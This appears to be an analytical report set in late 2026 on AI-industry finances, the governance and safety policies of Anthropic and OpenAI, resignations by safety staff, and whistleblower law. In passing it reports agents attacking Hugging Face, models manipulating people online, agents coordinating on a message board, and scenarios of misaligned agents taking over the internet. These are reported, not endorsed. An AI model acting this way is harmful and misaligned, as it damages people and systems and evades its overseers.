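| Cloud company pays its costs | −$6 billion | $0 | $4 billion of profit |

The cloud company has reported $10 billion of sales to a developer it invested in, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer builds a product that people buy, the investment was a good one. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses a large customer and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time. FTT had a similar weakness as collateral for FTX's loans to Alameda.

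Circular deals, in which a supplier funds its own customers, are legal, and the computing power they buy is real. Carmakers also lend customers money to buy their cars. But investors may mistake a supplier's own money for independent demand. This funding also covers only part of what AI developers have promised to spend. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That is many times what Microsoft had invested, so most of it has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

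Outside companies often build the data centres and rent them to hyperscalers on long leases. JRJ's *全球经济韧性正高悬“达摩克利斯之剑”* (2026) reports the BIS's concern that many of these leases contain exit clauses, that companies disclose too little about the terms, and that some may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. If a hyperscaler uses its exit clause, the builder loses the rent but still owes its lenders. A loan that seems to depend on one of the world's richest companies may therefore depend on the builder, a much weaker company.

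### Spending promises and revenue

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost far more than long ones, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. It had also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, including $121 billion with Google. These figures come from the company's amended filing,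 as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Rijo describes the commitments as covering the next two decades, which would average $45 billion a year, though the early years may cost more. The October filing already included over $530 billion of computing costs over the next eight to ten years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), or $53 billion to $66 billion a year. Anthropic's current revenue would barely cover that, and it has other costs, so it has to keep growing, though it could grow much more slowly than it has been.

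The company also has to keep its customers. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage and could cut back at any time, while many of its own bills are fixed for years. This mismatch is a warning sign of financial collapse.

Other facts are more reassuring. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash before it sold shares to the public. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of over $80 billion for that half-year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which rose in value as the company did. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

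OpenAI is in a weaker position. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given investors a revenue figure of $50 billion, compared with $70 billion in earlier reports. News outlets disagreed about what the figures meant. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still expected $70 billion for the year, according to the Kommersant article *FT* (Рождественская, 2026). Begeek's *OpenAI face à la réalité de ses revenus et de ses dépenses* (2026) treats both figures as annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. If so, OpenAI had corrected its account of current sales, which is more worrying than lowering a forecast.

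By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, 20% below its target, after growing 50% between the second and third quarters. Landymore also reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Annualised revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its fundraising target.

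These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and growth may resume after two flat months. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing quickly and sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. But a company with losses this large depends on investors continuing to buy its shares, just as many subprime borrowers depended on refinancing, and slower growth makes investors less willing to buy.

### Is this another subprime boom?

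The BIS compared AI investment with the booms in canals, railways and the internet, which ended in recessions (Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*). Its economists modelled AI development as a contest in which each company spends more to keep up with the others. Four companies competing for a market worth $100 billion gain a total of $20 billion if each spends $20 billion, but lose a total of $20 billion if each spends $30 billion. The BIS warned that the boom could become "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint.

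In that case, hyperscalers would probably cut spending first. Engineering firms and data-centre builders that had borrowed to expand would then struggle to repay. Investors in some funds that lend to AI businesses have already asked for their money back.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble could spread more easily through the financial system. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank put their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, which includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion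 Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

The comparison with subprime lending is still weak in important ways. Many subprime borrowers could repay only while house prices rose, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Much of the spending comes from companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which earn large profits from other businesses. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reported that most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years. Those lenders cannot all demand their money back in one week, as FTX's customers did. The Bank of England judged that the British financial system had been resilient, and *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, called the risks to financial stability moderate.

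The bulletin also warned that AI companies were moving from paying out of their own cash flow to borrowing, increasingly from private lenders. By June the BIS called the financing "increasingly leveraged", or reliant on debt (*Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, 2026). The subprime comparison fits the opaque loans to data-centre builders better than it fits Alphabet's bonds.

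The internet boom is probably the closest precedent for the developers themselves. The technology was real and became enormously valuable, but many early companies failed and their investors lost money. An AI bust could ruin a developer without causing a banking crisis, and past credit booms cannot show which developer is in danger.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes.

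| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

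Anthropic's co-founders own ordinary shares, so they have a financial stake in the company as well as control over it. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

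Business partners that invest in Anthropic get no ordinary votes, which limits the formal power a supplier can gain through a circular deal. A supplier could still pressure the company through its computing contracts.

The founders' control resembles that of Elizabeth Holmes, whose directors could not have removed her. The main difference is that the Trust chooses most of the directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks more like a competent governance body than one focused on AI safety. The Trust's value as a safeguard depends on whether trustees would oppose the founders on a decision worth billions, and whether employees would support the trustees.

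Huxiu reports that six of the nine safety-related risks Anthropic listed in the filing concern AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and models that improve their successors. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of danger. A change in wording is more informative. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in October that it might not notice its research speeding up until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

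Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic's business depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without that capability. If he is right about that, investors are paying for one of the capabilities that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dangerous.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

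The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for safety conditions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety questions. On paper, the committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's Trust. However, the Foundation and the corporation began with almost the same directors, so most of the people meant to oversee the business were also running it.

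In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Employees had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board may have judged Altman wrongly, but its legal right to remove him was of little use without the support of staff and investors. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem.

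### Dropping the promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was safely below a danger threshold or already had the required safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic had also pledged to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

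Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

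The argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. Suppose a careful developer creates a 1% chance of catastrophe and each of its two rivals a 3% chance, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer pauses and its rivals don't change, the total falls to 6%. If the rivals speed up to win its customers and each one's risk rises to 3.5%, the total returns to 7%, and if they speed up more than that, the pause increases the risk. A pause might also persuade governments or rivals to act, which would reduce the total. Nobody knows which effect would be largest, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe that a pause wouldn't help.

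Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay development if necessary. One applies when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close competitors and at least one takes less care. In that case it has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing.

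Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month it changed the policy. The funding round closed 12 days before the new policy took effect. This timing is consistent with financial pressure but does not establish it. Even without pressure from investors, the old pledge would have become more expensive as the company grew.

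OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. In April 2025, it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023. The revised version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The revision also dropped persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks. At the most dangerous level, called Critical, OpenAI must still halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

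Neither company promises to bear every cost of safety regardless of what others do. Their reasoning resembles the position of the rating agencies, each of which would have lost business by being strict alone. It may be sincere, and it is a strong argument for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic favours outside bodies that would judge every developer's safety case. In June it urged AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

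OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a small test of whether a company can afford to pause alone. Its revenue grew quickly in the third quarter even though it paused some training and delayed Astra. The delay may have hurt the company later. Sales have been flat since then, and Landymore's sources mainly blame the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, but nobody has shown that the pause caused that disappointment.

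### The November threshold

On 10 November 2026, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to its securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice on the company's news or policy pages.

A company can meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. The pace has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) that would normally take two.

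For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will accelerate further. In July 2026 it narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays constant. Changing a safety rule as it comes closer to applying can be a bad sign, since space shuttle engineers also kept revising what they considered acceptable. But Anthropic made this threshold harder to meet and still declared it met four months later.

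Anthropic based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on expectations is sensible because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmark scores. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was already about twice as fast as before, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision.

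The policy does not require a pause at this threshold. Anthropic instead plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It must report the results to at least one outside reviewer. The company also recommends that the whole industry protect models against the most capable governments and malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive, but has not promised to meet that standard alone. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold.

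The announcement could attract investors as well as worry them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats AI that rapidly improves itself as one of the promises behind the investment boom. A company about to sell shares therefore had a reason to say its research was accelerating. But the company also risked lawsuits if the statement misled investors, and METR had found evidence for the acceleration, so the announcement was probably not just marketing.

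### Which kind of failure the facts point to

| Fact | Bearing on financial collapse | Bearing on unsafe development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's losses and flat revenue | Strong | Indirect, through pressure to release models sooner |
| Circular deals and opaque loans | Strong | Slight |
| Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments | Strong | Moderate, because they make a pause more expensive |
| Founders' and directors' control | Moderate | Strong |
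| Conditional promises to pause | Slight | Strong |
| The November threshold | Slight | Strong |

Anthropic would owe much of the money it has committed to spend even if it stopped training new models. A pause would therefore save little, and it could slow the growth the company needs to pay those bills. Investors might worry that such contracts could bankrupt a company, while a safety regulator should worry that they make it harder for the company to pause.

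Harm from AI could also cause financial trouble. The Bank of England noted that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control, and called cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. A serious incident could bring lawsuits against a developer and drive away customers who pay by usage, just as the developer's fixed bills came due.

A financial bust could make AI more or less dangerous. Developers with less money would train fewer large models, which would slow the race between them. Anthropic gives that race as its reason for not pausing alone. But a company struggling to survive might also cut safety staff before it cut the products that bring in revenue.

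## Warnings from AI company employees

In the autumn of 2026, several people who had worked on safety at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned and warned that the companies were moving too fast to keep their systems under control. Employees' complaints had helped expose Theranos, but most of the AI warnings concerned a disaster that had not happened yet, which is much harder to check than a failed blood test.

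### Who left and what they said

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Huamani (2026) reported that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. In a post on X, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had passed 115 million views and that he had left two months before he would have fully owned any Anthropic shares.

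Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. This is compatible with his estimate, which depends mostly on systems that nobody has built. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

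Joe Benton published a statement supporting Coxon two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and cases in which Anthropic's models had manipulated people online, and thought it "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's. Benton, who was about to join METR, asked for stricter reporting of near misses and minimum standards for safety frameworks. He also noted that companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims.

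David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he believes grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

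Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies. In an open letter in the newsletter *Transformer*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race. He admitted that he had once played down the risks himself so he could keep doing work he loved. He also needs staff for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

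If many people followed his advice, the companies would lose some of the employees most likely to notice a problem and report it. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information than the public. But employees who stay may not speak up. Coxon told *Time* that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own work as safe as possible.

### How the companies replied

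An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but Robinson was criticising this pattern of acting after a serious failure.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon's post. He agreed that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was his fear that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

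Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He said pacing did not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time about how to control dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

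In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by the organisers' count. The signatures show how widely people shared the opinion, but they add no new evidence about Anthropic.

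### What OpenAI's leavers once had to sign

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Before mid-2024, those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause in its exit papers that allowed it to. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. It later published a policy that lets staff take concerns to government agencies. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024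 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

The agreements may have been only part of the problem. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. The 2024 reforms allowed Robinson to criticise OpenAI in a national magazine but did not give him a right to publish internal evidence. Shortly before his essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. The public does not know what they allegedly shared or with whom, and Bot Mutiny noted that no link to Robinson's departure had been reported.

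### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. An employee could therefore describe a serious danger accurately and still have no protection.

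California's SB 53 partly fixed this in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing, or silencing by contract, employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on their reports.

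SB 53's protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance would have to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. Finally, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company, so a post on X or an essay in *The Atlantic* is not protected.

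If a member of the OpenAI team that found agents using a message board in May had told the attorney general, the employee would have needed good reason to think that the notes pointed to a catastrophe, or that OpenAI had broken SB 53, to be protected by law. Neither was obvious at the time, so the law was least likely to protect the employee when a warning would have helped most.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader in that, since 2022, it has protected any employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. But a forecast that AI may become uncontrollable in a few years would probably not be specific enough.

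In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Federal law already protects people who report securities fraud. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, an employee who reported that a securities filing misdescribed its safety tests would have a stronger legal position than one who reported that the tests were honestly described but inadequate.

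### Which warnings someone could check

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz reported test results and laboratory practices that an inspector could compare with Theranos's records, but few warnings from AI company employees can be checked this way.

| Claim | Who made it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stopped an OpenAI training run two and a half hours after an alert | Robinson | Compare the alert log with the time of the shutdown |
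| He never met a colleague with practical safety experience in aviation, nuclear power or finance | Robinson | Look at staff's employment histories |
| OpenAI's main long-term safety team was sometimes short of computing power | Jan Leike, its former co-leader, in 2024 | Look at records of how OpenAI divided its computing power |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Ask Anthropic for its plan |
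| Anthropic's models manipulated people online | Benton | Read Anthropic's published account |
| AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger | No direct check |
| Companies are gambling with people's lives | Coxon | No direct check |

The most useful claim is Robinson's about the training run, which 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports from his essay. He said the episode came after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts already applied to this one, staff took five times as long as allowed. An investigator with a subpoena could establish in a day whether the limit applied.

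Records could also have settled the claim about computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike left, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He made that complaint more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in, but it was so general that it would have seemed prophetic after almost any safety failure.

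Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. This is a fair criticism of his post as evidence, but it does not show that no such documents existed. Publishing them could have exposed him to a lawsuit. SB 53 would have let him give them to the attorney general if he qualified, but the public would probably not have known about it.

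Waiting will not quickly show whether the forecasts are right either. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. If Hubinger is right, there is still about a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the coming year, so a year without one would be almost no evidence that he was wrong. Amodei's prediction about the internet has a shorter deadline, but he was predicting what agents could do, so evaluators would have to test their abilities in a sealed environment instead of waiting for an attack.

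The warnings also do little to distinguish one company from another. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Benton wrote that the problem was not about one company. Cheung's complaint identified a laboratory for CMS to inspect, whereas these warnings are more useful to lawmakers deciding whether the whole industry needs rules.

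Employees' warnings still carry some information about the technology. If the evidence inside the companies were reassuring, the people who see most of it should be calmer than everyone else, but Marks says they are more worried. However, many safety researchers joined because they were already worried. Benton, vouching for Hubinger's sincerity, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, so his concern began long before he saw Anthropic's latest models.

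### When chief executives give the same warning

Holmes said her blood tests were accurate, and Bankman-Fried told a Senate committee that FTX kept customers' assets separate. Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide warned that some of its loans could bring catastrophe, but only in internal emails to fellow executives. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, describe the danger in public. Bengio wrote that when he briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his.

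One explanation is that the warnings were sincere. Coxon gave up his shares, so he had no reason to inflate Anthropic's value, and he said executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Amodei also backed his warning with a commitment that outsiders could check, and METR staff were working inside Anthropic within weeks. A company that only wanted attention could have published the essay without making that commitment.

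The other explanation is marketing. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and suspected that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

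Both explanations can be true of the same person. Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings from employees who left and gave up money, but a better one for warnings from a chief executive whose company was about to sell shares. Even so, Amodei's motives matter less to a regulator than what Anthropic discloses. Anthropic spoke openly about the danger in general but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

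Public warnings also create a legal risk that advertising usually doesn't. California is already arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. If a group of agents causes the kind of damage Amodei described, Anthropic's lawyers will struggle to argue that nobody at the company foresaw it.
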